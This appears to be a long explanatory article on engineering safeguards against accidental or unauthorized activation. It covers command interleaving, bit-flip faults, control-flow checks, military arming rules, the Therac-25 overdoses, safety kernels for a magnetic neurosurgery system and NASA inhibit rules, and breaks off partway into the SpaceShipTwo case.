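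A flipped bit can make the program open the door without authorization in two ways. In a jump-ahead fault, the flipped bit is in the address of the next instruction. If the new address is also valid, the processor continues from there and may skip the checks and run the instructions that open the door. In a wrong-branch fault, the program reaches the check but takes the wrong branch. A processor typically records the result of a comparison in a single bit, called a flag, and uses it to choose a branch. If the flag flips, the program takes the "authorized" branch even though nobody authorized the action.

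Corrupted data has been a practical concern in aviation. In October 2025, an Airbus A320 flown by JetBlue pitched suddenly, and FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* reports that 22 people were injured. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data used by the flight controls. *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*, a Greek news report from reporter.gr, says the remedy for about two-thirds of the affected aircraft was to return to an earlier version of the software. Command interleaving would not suit a flight-control computer, because the computer has to keep acting.

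Adding checks doesn't protect against a fault that occurs after them. Suppose three checks feed an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when all its inputs are 1, and that output starts the door motor. If each check is wrongly 1 with probability 0.001 and they are independent, all three will be wrong at once one time in a billion. But if the output bit flips from 0 to 1 with probability 0.001, the door will open wrongly about one time in a thousand, however many checks there are.

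### How command interleaving works

Williams divides the operation into steps that alternate between hardware and software, with a signal from outside needed at three points. The hardware that performs the operation has four states:

1. **Unconfigurable.** It has no power, or its signal lines are cut off, so it cannot accept settings.
2. **Configurable but not configured.** It can accept settings but has none, so it does not respond to a command.
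3. **Configured.** It can perform the operation if it receives the right command.
4. **Initiating.** It is performing the operation, and the software can no longer stop it.

The three outside signals are an authorization from a person, sensor readings showing that conditions are right, and a command to act now. They must come from at least two independent sources. The software checks for the relevant signal before each step and enables each piece of hardware only just before it is needed.

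The most important protection is that the hardware can't work without data carried in the signals, and the system keeps no copy of that data. A processor that jumps ahead to the final instructions therefore has nothing useful to send. This also protects against the software taking a wrong branch. If the software only compared an incoming code with a stored one, a single flipped flag could make it accept a wrong code. Here, a flipped flag would still leave the processor without the data the hardware needs.

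Williams also suggests keeping the final instructions out of executable memory until the sensors have confirmed the conditions, which applies least privilege over time. Before then, if a fault makes the program jump ahead, there is no dangerous code for it to execute.

The software must not retry an operation automatically, because the first attempt may have succeeded even though the message reporting its success was lost. A retry would then perform the operation twice, as when a shopper is charged twice for one purchase. Checking first whether the operation has happened does not fully solve the problem, because the fault that lost the message may also affect the check. Any second attempt needs a fresh authorization.

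### Opening an airlock

Williams names the sensors an airlock would need but does not work the example through. Applying the general design gives a sequence like this:

| Step | What happens | Door controller afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A crew member sends an authorization containing a complex code | Unconfigurable |
| 2 | Software turns the controller on through two lines, one of which must go high and the other low | Configurable but not configured |
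| 3 | Sensors show that the inner door is shut and that the pressure in the airlock equals the pressure outside | Configurable but not configured |
| 4 | Software writes the controller's settings, using data from the authorization and the sensor messages | Configured |
| 5 | A crew member sends the command to open, which contains another code | Configured |
| 6 | Software checks its records of all three signals one after another, then passes on the codes | Initiating; the door opens |

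Each wait has a time limit, after which the system returns to a safe state. If the door jams at step 6, the wait times out and the crew has to start again.

If a particle makes the processor jump to the opening instructions before step 2, nothing happens because the controller is off. Even if a short circuit also turned the controller on, it would still have no settings. If the jump happens between steps 4 and 5, the controller is ready and only the missing command code keeps the door shut. Protection is weakest then, but a person has already authorized the opening and the pressures are equal, so an early opening would probably do less harm.

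The sensors partly check one another. If the inner-door switch sticks at "shut" while the door is open, the airlock contains cabin air, so its pressure won't match the vacuum outside. But if both pressure sensors share a power supply and read zero when it fails, their readings will look like a vacuum on both sides of the outer door. If the inner-door switch were stuck as well, the software would configure the controller while the station was open to the airlock. The design assumes two independent faults, but the failed supply alone would produce two false readings.

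A mistaken crew member is harder to guard against. The rule about two independent sources lets one person supply both the authorization and the command, because the sensors count as the second source. If that person wrongly believes a colleague in the airlock has a sealed helmet, all three signals will be valid and the door will open. A helmet sensor would catch this mistake, but only if the designers had thought to include one.

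Two practical questions remain open. Williams wants no part of the embedded system to store authorization codes, but the authorization arrives at step 1 and the software may need data from it at step 4, so something has to hold that data. The controller also needs a way to respond only to the right codes without comparing them with a stored copy. Encrypting the stored settings and sending the key in the messages might achieve this, because a wrong key would produce useless settings. Williams mentions decryption as one way to make the hardware configurable, but leaves the mechanism to the designer.

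The transistor or relay that connects the motor to its power also needs protection, because a short across it could run the motor without any codes. Cooper found a similar problem with the unique signal, where almost all the remaining risk came from ways to bypass it. Separate breaks in the power line, which NASA calls inhibits, address that risk.

### Testing the probability formula

Williams gives one formula, for the benefit of enabling hardware late. An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor stop what it is doing and run a particular routine. It takes effect only if an enable bit is on and a signal has arrived. If the bit stays off until needed, stray particles have to flip it and also create a false signal. The probability of both is

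*P*F = *P*E × 2*P*S = 2*P*E²

where *P*E is the chance of wrongly turning on the enable bit and *P*S is the chance of a false signal in one particular place. The 2 is there because the false signal can arise in either of two places, an input latch or a status register. Williams sets *P*S equal to *P*E because the transistors have the same size, orientation and manufacturing process.

If *P*E is 0.001, the formula gives a probability of 2 in a million. If the software had enabled the interrupt at start-up, a false signal alone would have been enough to cause the accident, with a probability of about 2 in 1,000. Enabling the interrupt late appears to make the accident a thousand times less likely.

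The argument from transistor size can justify equal probabilities, but multiplying them requires the two flips to be independent. A single particle might flip both if the similar transistors are close together on a chip. According to *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025), more than 40% of particle impacts in one common kind of memory, with features smaller than 40 nanometers, flip two or more bits in the same word. *Neutron induced strike* (2016) notes reports of multiple flips in logic circuits too, even though engineers' standard model still included only one flip at a time.

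The 40% figure does not apply directly here, because memory cells are packed tightly and most multiple flips would miss this pair of bits. But a much smaller share would still matter. If 1% of the particles that turn on the enable bit also create a false signal, the probability rises from 2 in a million to about 12 in a million. Late enabling then reduces the risk by a factor of about 170 instead of 1,000, which is still well worth the small effort it takes.

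Placing the two bits far apart would reduce the shared failures, though perhaps not to zero. *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) describes how ordinary radiation tests can mistake distant flips caused by one particle for separate events, which would make the bits look more independent than they are.

Uncertainty about the environment has a similar effect. Suppose *P*E is 0.01 in one mission out of ten and zero in the rest. The average *P*E is 0.001, for which the formula gives 2 in a million. The correct result, found by applying the formula to each mission and then averaging, is 0.1 × 2 × 0.01², or 20 in a million. Using the average *P*E can give the wrong result for the fleet even when the formula holds within each mission, because a bad mission raises the chance of both faults.

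### Batons, handshakes and later software checks

Leveson's 1986 survey already included several small techniques for the same purpose. In a handshake, two parts of a system exchange signals before either proceeds, so one stray signal is not enough to make them proceed. Programmers could avoid using all zeros to mean "go", since a dead wire or a cleared memory can produce zeros. They could also set a critical flag as late as possible, which is the software version of Williams's late enabling.

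The baton is the closest to command interleaving. Suppose the baton starts as the number 7, the first check adds 5, and the second multiplies by 3. The dangerous routine runs only if it receives 36. If the program skipped the first check, the routine would receive 21 and would not run. But the baton gives no protection if the processor jumps past the routine's comparison or the flag for that comparison flips. In Williams's design, the hardware needs the data itself to act, so skipping a comparison would not let the action happen.

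The Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) describes a related but stricter technique called come-from programming. In its example, a hospital computer has one routine, GO, that requests a dose of medication and another, ADMIN, that gives it. ADMIN checks which code the processor was running immediately before and rejects any request that did not come from GO. This also catches accidental jumps into ADMIN, as long as they land before the check. The handbook warns that the technique is laborious and that few compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, support it.

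Later methods let a tool add such checks throughout a program. *Evaluating the Efficiency of Software-only Techniques to Detect SEU and SET* (2023) gives each block of instructions its own number. The program stores that number at the start of the block and checks it at the end, so a jump into the middle of the block normally fails the check. A jump to the very start passes, because the block then stores its own correct number. A baton would catch that jump because it depends on the earlier steps. *Dependability in Embedded Systems* (2024) surveys methods that compare a signature computed as the program runs with the expected one, and these would also catch the jump if the signature depends on the previous block. To detect wrong branches, the 2023 method repeats each test at both destinations. If a single flipped flag caused the wrong branch, the repeated test should disagree with the first.

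Security engineers study the same two faults because attackers can cause them deliberately. *Detecting Fault Injection Attacks with Runtime Verification* (2019) calls them jump attacks and test inversion, and proposes monitors to detect them. The monitors can handle several inverted tests, but they may miss a jump out of a block followed immediately by a jump back. An attacker could arrange those two jumps, but they would happen by accident only if two faults occurred in the right places. *Survey of Control-Flow Integrity Techniques for Embedded and Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2021) similarly notes that accidental errors are usually single and hard to predict, while a skilled attacker can combine steps that each look valid into a sequence that checks designed for accidents won't detect.

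### Military rules for arming commands

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) is mandatory for Air Force nuclear weapon software, though a program that cannot comply may seek a deviation. The standard lets the software issue the final command to launch or release a weapon only after "two distinct human affirmations that the human operator cannot inadvertently actuate". Prearming, the first reversible consent at the start of a mission, can count as one, but an authorization code the crew entered before the mission cannot, because it is not evidence of what anyone intends now.

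Several rules concern the unique signal for prearming. The source code and configuration files must not hold the pattern in directly usable form. The software may assemble the signal only "as a result of operator action". It may not try to repair a damaged signal, except with standard mathematical error correction, and it must overwrite the signal in memory after sending it. These rules are more practical than Williams's rule against any storage because they allow the pattern to be in memory briefly, but a usable signal would be available if a jump-ahead fault occurred during that time.

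The requirements deliberately make stopping easier than starting. One human action must be enough to withdraw consent. After certain failures, the software must always try to send a command that makes the weapon safe, ahead of all other messages. Requiring a handshake or a second approval for that command would only add ways for it to fail. The Air Force also tells designers to avoid a system that prearms automatically unless somebody intervenes.

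The Department of Defense handbook covers military software more generally, and Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) still builds on it. The handbook calls for "two or more unique operator actions" to start any potentially hazardous function. A device that needs several signals to act "shall not receive all of the necessary signals from a single input/output register", because one corrupted register could then supply them all. Safety-critical functions must also have "one and only one possible path leading to their execution".

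The handbook also warns that adding more comparisons can fail to protect a program. It reports that several compilers turn every comparison in a program into a test of the same processor flag, so a single failure can make all the checks pass at once. Cooper found the same weakness in the design with 429 tests.

Both documents also restrict the bit patterns that represent dangerous states. The Air Force forbids patterns of all ones or all zeros and requires that two flipped bits never turn one valid value into another. The handbook calls for at least four bits each for "safe" and "armed", and no error of one, two or three bits may turn "safe" into "armed". It also forbids making one pattern the exact inverse of the other, presumably because a single fault that inverted every bit would otherwise arm the weapon.

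Four bits are too few to meet these conditions. If no error of three or fewer bits can turn one four-bit pattern into another, the two must differ in all four positions, which makes them exact inverses. The handbook illustrates the difficulty with 1010 and 0111, which are not inverses, but a three-bit error turns one into the other. Five bits are enough, because 10101 and 01011 differ in four positions and agree in the last.

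### What is tested and what is argued

Williams supports command interleaving with a table of states instead of an experiment. For each state of the hardware and software, Williams considers whether a fault could move the system closer to the operation, and whether one more fault could complete it. In this analysis, the only step forward that the hardware can cause is a short circuit that turns the controller on. Williams rules out the later steps because an accident could not produce the data they require.

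That conclusion depends on the data being complex enough, and Williams gives no minimum length or probability. Sandia's experience with unique signals shows why this matters, since damaged equipment does not produce patterns like fair coin tosses, and leftovers from a test might contain a complete valid message. Williams claims protection only against two independent faults that leave the software running. The design does not cover cyberattacks or combinations of three or more faults. The paper reports no working device, fault-injection test or field record.

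In a fault-injection test, engineers deliberately flip bits and watch what the system does. The Department of Defense handbook says such tests should make up a considerable part of testing for critical software, but warns that testing alone is not sufficient. Williams considers it impractical to model every jump-ahead fault because the processor's registers could hold too many different values, but a partial test would still be informative. A small controller with 10,000 bits of memory and registers has 10,000 possible single flips at any moment and about 50 million possible pairs. A simulator could try all the single flips and a large sample of the pairs at each step of the airlock sequence. One unwanted opening would disprove the claim for that controller, and finding none would be much better evidence for it than the table. Fires, melted boards and shorts around the controller would still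 need physical tests like the ones that filled Sandia's burned board room.

The drawbacks of this design are easier to see than the benefits. In extreme cold, an unpowered controller may need a full second to warm up, which is too slow for emergency braking, so Williams recommends cutting off its signals instead of its power. Braking also fits the design poorly because the design treats not acting as the safe default, which is wrong when a car is about to hit something. Every time limit, required message and ban on retrying adds a way for the brakes to fail. In an airlock, the same failures usually mean that the crew has to start again.

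## Two medical machines: the Therac-25 and the Magnetic Stereotaxis System

Williams's airlock software can't open the door on its own, because it lacks data that only the crew and the sensors can supply. The software in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) first offered for sale in late 1982, had no such limit. It set the strength of the beam, positioned the equipment that made the beam safe to use, and checked whether the two matched. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses.

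The Therac-25 offered two kinds of treatment. For tumors near the surface, it used a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumors, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which a filter then evened out. This required roughly 100 times as much beam current as the electron treatment. A turntable carried the equipment for both treatments, and the main safety rule was that the X-ray current must never flow unless the X-ray equipment was in the path of the beam.

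### How the software came to have sole authority

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces the problem to AECL's earlier products. The company had built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French partner by adding a computer to machines that already worked without one. The computer made them more convenient, but the original hardware interlocks stayed. The Therac-20 had separate circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks.

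AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all of these protections. Some hardware checks remained, but safety depended much more on the software. One programmer wrote it over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program. Leveson cautions in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only part of how AECL developed and tested the software is known.

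In March 1983 AECL analyzed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from a dangerous event to the failures that could cause it. The analysis put the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at 1 in 100 billion and of "Computer selects wrong mode" at 4 in a billion, without justifying either figure. It assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left out any that remained. It counted only computer failures caused by faulty parts or random disturbances, such as the flipped bits that Williams designs against. Even if both figures were right for those failures, they did not include the risk of a programming error, which would recur whenever an operator pressed the right keys at the right speed.

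### Retyping and the "proceed" key

Before each treatment, the operator positioned the patient and set the field size, the machine's angle and any accessories by hand. The operator then typed in the prescription and retyped the hand-set values at a console outside the room. The software compared the two sets of values and allowed treatment only if they matched. Retyping gave some protection against slips, because an operator who had set the wrong angle in the room might still type the right one from the prescription.

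Operators complained that retyping the settings took too long. Before installing the first machine, AECL changed the program so that pressing the return key copied each value from the treatment room. Operators could then complete the form by quickly pressing return several times, and the software compared each number with itself. In terms of the common-cause formula, the share of failures common to both entries rose almost to 1, because only a careful operator might still read each value before pressing the key. The keypad that turned five keystrokes into 48 events had the same weakness. A better compromise might have been to require retyping only for the few settings that could do serious harm.

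The machine also required the operator's approval to continue after some faults. These faults only paused the treatment, and the operator could resume it by pressing P, for "proceed", up to five times before a full reset became necessary. Other faults suspended the treatment and required a full reset right away. The screen displayed the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain.

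These stops were common. One operator testified that most had nothing to do with patient safety, and that her training had left her thinking an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. At 40 a day, there would be 10,000 in a working year, and an operator who investigated every one might never find an overdose. The design therefore made it predictable that operators would press P without much thought. Security engineers call this approval fatigue, meaning that people tend to approve requests without reading them when requests are frequent. The keypress formally counted as positive human input, but it gave the machine no information about the patient.

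### The overdose at Tyler

On March 21, 1986, a man came to a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, for his ninth treatment after an operation to remove a tumor from his back. He was prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) from the electron beam. The operator typed quickly and entered "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the letter, and pressed return several times to skip past the other entries, which were correct. When the screen showed that the beam was ready, she pressed B to turn it on.

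Leveson and Turner reconstruct what the program was doing in the meantime:

1. When the cursor first reached the end of the form, the program treated the entries as complete and began setting up the beam for X-rays. The magnets that bend the beam needed about eight seconds.
2. The program filled those seconds by running a short delay routine several times. The routine was supposed to notice any edits, but it looked for them only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run.
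3. The operator corrected the letter after the first run and got back to the end of the form before the eight seconds were up. The part of the program that set the beam never registered the change.
4. A different part of the program controlled the turntable. It read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The screen displayed the corrected entry too, so everything the operator could see agreed with the prescription.

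Programmers call this a race condition, an error that depends on which of several simultaneous activities finishes first. It left the beam at the current used for X-rays, but without the X-ray equipment in its path.

The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "malfunction 54". The beam had overwhelmed the detectors, so the dose display showed only 6 of 202 units delivered, apparently an underdose. The operator pressed P, and the machine fired again. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get up when the second burst hit his arm. Later tests suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in a small area, about 90 to 140 times the intended dose. He died of his injuries five months after the accident.

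Leveson wanted every operator to have an independent source of information. In Tyler, that source was the patient, whom the operator normally watched on a monitor and heard over an intercom. That day the monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the patient had to pound on the door to get the operator's attention.

The manufacturer, AECL, was also too confident in the machine to learn from its users' reports. After the first overdose, at Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985, the clinic's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. When a clinic in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspected overdose in January 1986, AECL said that an overdose was impossible. It told the hospital in Tyler the same thing and suggested checking for an electrical problem. The hospital found none and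 put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same kind of correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The operator and the hospital's physicist then worked out that the malfunction depended on how quickly she typed.

The return-key shortcut did not create the programming error, but it did make it much easier to finish a correction within eight seconds.

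### Casualties and repairs

AECL had installed only eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. Leveson and Turner attribute three deaths, two in Tyler and one in Yakima, to the six overdoses. Cha (1991) counts four in *A Safety-Critical Software Design and Verification Technique*. The higher figure may include a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, who received an overdose in July 1985 but died of cancer that November.

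The best evidence for keeping the hardware interlocks comes from the Therac-20, which had them and whose software contained a related error. At a teaching center in Chicago, a physicist had noticed that fuses and circuit breakers tripped whenever new students started using the machine. After the Tyler accidents became known, the physicist traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the form. The center lost some fuses and time to the error, but Leveson and Turner report no injuries from it on the Therac-20. The comparison is unusually close to a controlled experiment, although the two machines differed in other ways.

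After the Tyler accidents, AECL first told users to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. This crude limit on authority closed off one way operators could trigger the known fault, but the software still had the same control over the beam.

The sixth overdose, in Yakima in January 1987, came from a different error. The program used a one-byte variable to record that it still had to check the turntable's position, and added one to it on every pass through a setup routine. Any value except zero meant "check". Every 256th pass returned the variable to zero, and if the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the program skipped the check. If the timing was random, this would happen about once in 256 presses. It was harmless when the turntable was in the right place, but in Yakima the turntable was in the wrong place. Storing a fixed nonzero value instead of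 adding one would have prevented the error, as would following the advice in Leveson's survey against letting all zeros mean "go".

The machine was recalled in 1987 for extensive changes, including hardware safeguards against software errors. Others had asked for some of these changes much earlier. AECL blamed the Hamilton overdose on a small switch that reported the turntable's position, and modified the switch. A consultant to the clinic recommended adding a potentiometer, a second kind of position sensor, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for more hardware interlocks in November 1985. The potentiometer alone would probably not have prevented the Tyler accidents, because the turntable there was in the right position for the operator's corrected entry. Preventing them required an interlock that compared the turntable's position with the beam current.

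### Giving the final decision to a small program

A hardware interlock works well for a rule as simple as the Therac-25's, but some rules are hard to build from switches, such as one requiring six currents to combine to push an object in the right direction. A safety kernel is meant for these harder rules. Every dangerous command must pass through the kernel, so engineers can concentrate on verifying it and assume that the rest of the program contains errors.

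Computer-security researchers had already developed the security kernel, which controls all access to classified information and enforces the rules about who may read it, even when other programs attempt forbidden access. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked which safety rules a kernel could enforce in the same way. He concluded that it could guarantee that "certain faults of commission will not occur". A fault of commission is an action the system must not take, as distinct from a fault of omission, which is a failure to take a required action.

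Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, sets out Rushby's argument as two conditions. First, the kernel must control everything that the safety rule mentions. Second, nothing outside the kernel may be able to break the rule, whatever it does. If *P* is the rule and *op\** is the set of all possible sequences of operations, inside or outside the kernel, engineers have to show that

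∀ *α* ∈ *op\** : *P*(*α*)

In words, *P* holds after every sequence *α*. For the Therac-25, *P* could be "the X-ray current is off or the X-ray equipment is in place". The kernel would then refuse to turn on the beam after any sequence of keystrokes that left the current and the turntable mismatched, so nobody would have to foresee that an operator might type quickly or that a flag might be cleared too early.

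The formula also shows why required actions are harder to enforce. The possible sequences include one in which the rest of the software does nothing. That sequence satisfies the rule "never fire the wrong beam" but violates "deliver the prescribed dose." A kernel that only checks commands can't make up for one that never arrives. Designers can have the kernel generate the missing command, but then they have to put part of the control program inside it. If they do this for every required action, the kernel becomes as large and as hard to verify as the software it was supposed to restrict.

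Engineers can sometimes arrange the hardware so that the required action happens by default. Leveson's 1986 survey gives the example of a steam turbine governor, which controls the valves that admit steam. The governor had to be able to close the valves within a few hundred milliseconds, because a failure to act (an error of omission) might let the turbine destroy itself. It also had to avoid ever opening them spuriously, which would be an error of commission.

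The designers divided the software between two processors. The upper level handled supervision and the less important control functions, and its failure could not endanger the turbine. A small lower level checked its own processor and whether the incoming signals made sense. If a check failed, fail-safe hardware returned the output to a safe state without needing a correct command from the software. The lower level used no interrupts except one that stopped the processor after a serious memory fault, so its operations ran in a predictable order and engineers could test it more thoroughly. The design depends on closed valves being safe, as they are for a turbine, though a false alarm stops it from generating electricity.

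### A kernel for brain surgery

The Magnetic Stereotaxis System was an experimental machine for neurosurgery that the University of Virginia developed with outside partners. It moved a small magnet, called a seed, through the brain to a tumor, where the seed could deliver drugs or kill tissue with heat. Six superconducting magnets around the patient's head pulled the seed. Two X-ray cameras at right angles tracked its position, and the computer showed that position on scans taken before the operation so that the surgeon could steer.

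A wrong current could drag the seed through healthy tissue. If one of the six magnets failed, the field would suddenly distort, and the software had to shut down the other five quickly. Knight, Cass and colleagues report in *Testing a Safety-Critical Application* that they first assumed they would write an extremely simple program to reduce the risk of errors, but gave up on this because the surgeon needed several detailed displays. The finished design had programs on several networked computers, and much of the software came from outside suppliers.

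Kevin Wika and John Knight of the University of Virginia built a safety kernel for the system. Their paper *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* identifies 42 safety policies, or rules that had to hold to prevent injury. The table gives six of their examples, with what a kernel would need to do and know to enforce each.

| Policy | Response needed | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
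| The requested coil current must be between −100 and +100 amperes | Refuse the command | The command itself |
| An X-ray source must be off for 0.2 seconds before it comes on | Refuse the command | When the source last switched off |
| The total X-ray dose in one operation must stay below 100 millirem | Refuse further exposures | The dose so far |
| The currents must push the seed within 5 degrees of the desired direction | Refuse the command | The seed's position and the shape of the field |
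| If the seed moves faster than 2 millimeters per second, the currents must go to zero | Cut the currents | The seed's true speed |
| If the cameras lose the seed while it is moving, the currents must go to zero | Cut the currents | Whether the cameras can still see the seed |

The first four match Rushby's argument well because the kernel only has to refuse something, but the last two require it to act. The last two resemble what Rushby's *Critical System Properties* (1993) calls protection systems, which the nuclear industry uses, rather than the kernels used in computer security. The kernel can enforce them only if it keeps running, receives timely readings and has a working way to cut the currents, and Rushby's guarantee does not cover those conditions.

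Knight and Wika also drew up 43 policies for the university's research reactor. Most of their published examples forbid something or call for a shutdown when a reading passes a limit. One instead requires the software to adjust a control rod at least once a second according to the reactor's power. A kernel could detect a late adjustment and shut the reactor down, but it would have to include the controller to make the right adjustment itself.

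The designers put the kernel between the surgeon's application and the hardware. The application could request a current or an X-ray exposure, but only the kernel could access the devices. This is least privilege applied to a whole program. Knight and Wika distinguish this design from other proposed safety kernels, which offer useful checking services but protect the patient only if the application uses them properly. In the Tyler accidents, the routine that should have checked for edits stopped checking for them, so a kernel that depended on the application to use it properly might not have helped.

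### What the builders found hard

Knight and Wika sorted the policies into twelve categories and selected the six most closely tied to the devices, because the devices are what can injure people. They left out categories such as the operator's input, configuration data and the information displayed to the operator. Enforcing these would have brought smaller benefits and made the kernel larger, slower, more expensive and harder to verify.

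It was also hard to decide whether a command was right. Infinitely many combinations of the six currents produce the same force on the seed, and there was no known way to compute the best one, so the kernel had no single correct answer to compare with the application's. However, the force that a given set of currents will produce is easy to calculate. Knight and colleagues therefore used a reversal check, which works back from a calculation's output to its input. If the surgeon wants the seed to move left and the proposed currents would push it upward, the check fails, whatever mistake led to those currents. This confirms the result much better than running the original calculation twice, because the original and reverse calculations are unlikely to contain matching errors.

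Working on a real machine convinced Wika and Knight that a kernel would usually have to coexist with a large amount of unreliable software (*A Safety Kernel Architecture*, 1994). Some of that software might be underneath the kernel, in the operating system, where a fault could stop the kernel or corrupt its data. Wika's *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* showed that the kernel could enforce its rules reliably despite certain component failures. This guarantee is weaker than Rushby's condition, under which nothing outside the kernel can break the rule.

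Wika and Knight used a tool to generate the kernel's code from a formal statement of the policies. This removes one opportunity for programming errors, but it does not help if a policy is missing or wrong. The Therac-25 may make kernels look more powerful than they are, because coding errors played a part in its accidents, which Leveson and Turner consider fairly unusual for computer-related accidents. More often, a requirement overlooks some condition, and a kernel generated from that requirement would overlook it too.

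Knight reports in *Safety Analysis* that tests of the kernel on the surgical system showed excellent performance, but gives no figures. The system was a prototype for demonstration and evaluation. These results show that engineers could build such a kernel for a complicated machine, but there are no patient data from which to estimate how many injuries it would prevent.

### Permitted commands and false readings

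A kernel can't detect that a permitted command is wrong for a particular patient. If the operator in Tyler had not noticed that she had typed "x", the Therac-25 would have moved the X-ray equipment into place and given the patient a correctly filtered X-ray treatment that no doctor had ordered. A kernel enforcing the safety rule would have allowed the treatment because the current and the turntable position would have matched. To catch the mistake, the machine would have needed to compare the entry with a prescription from another source. Hospitals often have a second person make such comparisons. Permission limits on AI agents likewise can't catch a permitted command used on the wrong file.

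False readings are a problem even for the rules that a kernel does enforce. *Development of a Software Safety Process and a Case Study* (Knight, 1993) lists ways in which the surgical system's X-ray equipment could fail, including returning an outdated image. The policy for losing sight of the seed would not help, because the seed is still visible in the old image. If the kernel calculated speed from successive images, a seed moving at 4 millimeters per second, twice the limit, would travel 12 millimeters in three seconds while its measured speed was zero. Timestamping each image would catch this fault if the camera supplied the time, rather than the program that received the image.

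A camera calibration error would be harder to catch. According to Knight and colleagues, a small one can cause a large error in the seed's calculated position. If both calculations in the reversal check used that position, the check would probably miss the error, because both would be correct for a seed at the wrong position. The surgeon would see the same wrong position on the screen, so the proposed currents, the kernel's check and the surgeon's approval would all depend on the same error.

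Traffic lights show how two checks can each catch faults that the other misses. An American traffic signal has a hardware monitor outside its controller, which switches the lights to flashing if conflicting directions both get a green. The monitor checks the signals themselves, so it can catch a short circuit that turns on a green light without any command from the software. But it applies the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds everywhere between one direction losing its green and a conflicting direction getting one. Ammann considers an intersection that needs six seconds. If faulty software allows only five, the monitor accepts it. A kernel inside the controller could hold the correct figure for that intersection and block the early change before any driver saw it, but it would miss the short circuit. Ammann therefore recommends using both.

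The same combination would suit the surgical system, with a separate sensor to measure the actual magnetic field and a kernel to check the commands. Neither would settle what to do when the safety rules interfere with the operation. The system needs X-rays to locate the magnetic seed, but the total dose must stay below 100 millirem. If a long operation reached that limit, the cameras would have to stop, the computer could no longer track the seed, and the currents would go to zero with the seed still partway through the patient's brain. The surgeon might then have good reason to exceed the limit, so the designers would have to decide in advance whether anyone could authorize it.

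## Two spaceflight failures: SpaceShipTwo and the Odysseus lander

A limit on a dangerous operation has to be removed when someone needs to perform that operation. On October 31, 2014, the copilot of the rocket plane SpaceShipTwo released a lock about 15 seconds too early, and the vehicle broke apart in the air. In February 2024, the Odysseus moon lander reached the moon unable to fire a laser it needed for landing, because its builders had not released a safety switch before launch. NASA's rules for equipment on the International Space Station did not apply to either craft, but both can be compared against them.

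### How NASA counts inhibits

NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (2019) requires more controls for hazards that could do more harm. A critical hazard could injure someone without disabling them, or cause the loss of a major piece of station equipment. No single failure or operator error may cause it, so designers must provide two controls. A catastrophic hazard could kill or disable someone, or destroy the station or a spacecraft built to carry a crew. Two failures, two operator errors or one of each must not cause it, so designers must provide three controls.

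When the hazard is an operation that might start by accident, the controls are usually inhibits, which are breaks between an energy source and the function it drives. For example, a radio transmitter whose beam could cause a catastrophe needs three independent inhibits. If it runs on direct current, at least one of them must break the return side of the circuit, so that current can't flow even if a stray connection to the power supply bypasses every switch on the supply side.

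Under the station rules, controls are independent if "no single credible failure, event, or environment can eliminate more than one ...". Two switches that the same leak could short out therefore don't count as two independent controls. NASA applies the same idea to commands from the ground. Controllers may send several commands as a chain, but the chain may remove no more than one inhibit.

Counting failures avoids the need to estimate very small probabilities, but three poor inhibits count as much as three good ones. NASA accepts that extra controls can make some designs, such as pressure vessels, too complex to work, so it allows generous safety margins for those instead. NASA's separate rules for spacecraft that carry people set a lower minimum. Such a craft must survive any one failure without a catastrophe, and where it must survive more depends on the safety analysis.

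For software, NASA's *SWE-134* requires that "operator overrides of software functions require at least two independent actions by an operator". It also forbids any design in which a single software event or action can start a known hazard. Under the accompanying guidance, independent actions need different input mechanisms, such as a touchscreen and a physical button, or different software contexts, such as separate windows.

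This protects well against a slip, because someone who accidentally brushes the touchscreen is unlikely to press the button as well. Like double intent in nuclear weapons, it is much weaker against a mistaken belief. Two other items in the same rule cover some such mistakes. The software must check that the necessary conditions hold before it executes a safety-critical command, and it must reject commands that arrive in a dangerous order.

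### How SpaceShipTwo's feather worked

Scaled Composites, a California aircraft developer, built SpaceShipTwo to carry tourists to the edge of space for Virgin Galactic. A carrier aircraft released it at high altitude, and a rocket motor drove it almost straight up. The twin tail booms and the rear third of the wing, which the company called the feather, pivoted upward by 60 degrees to slow the fall back into the atmosphere.

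To raise the feather, the copilot first moved a lock handle to withdraw the hooks holding it down, then pulled the feather handle to make compressed-air actuators push it up. An interlock prevented the copilot from pulling the feather handle while the locks were closed. This design looks like a sound use of two confirmations.

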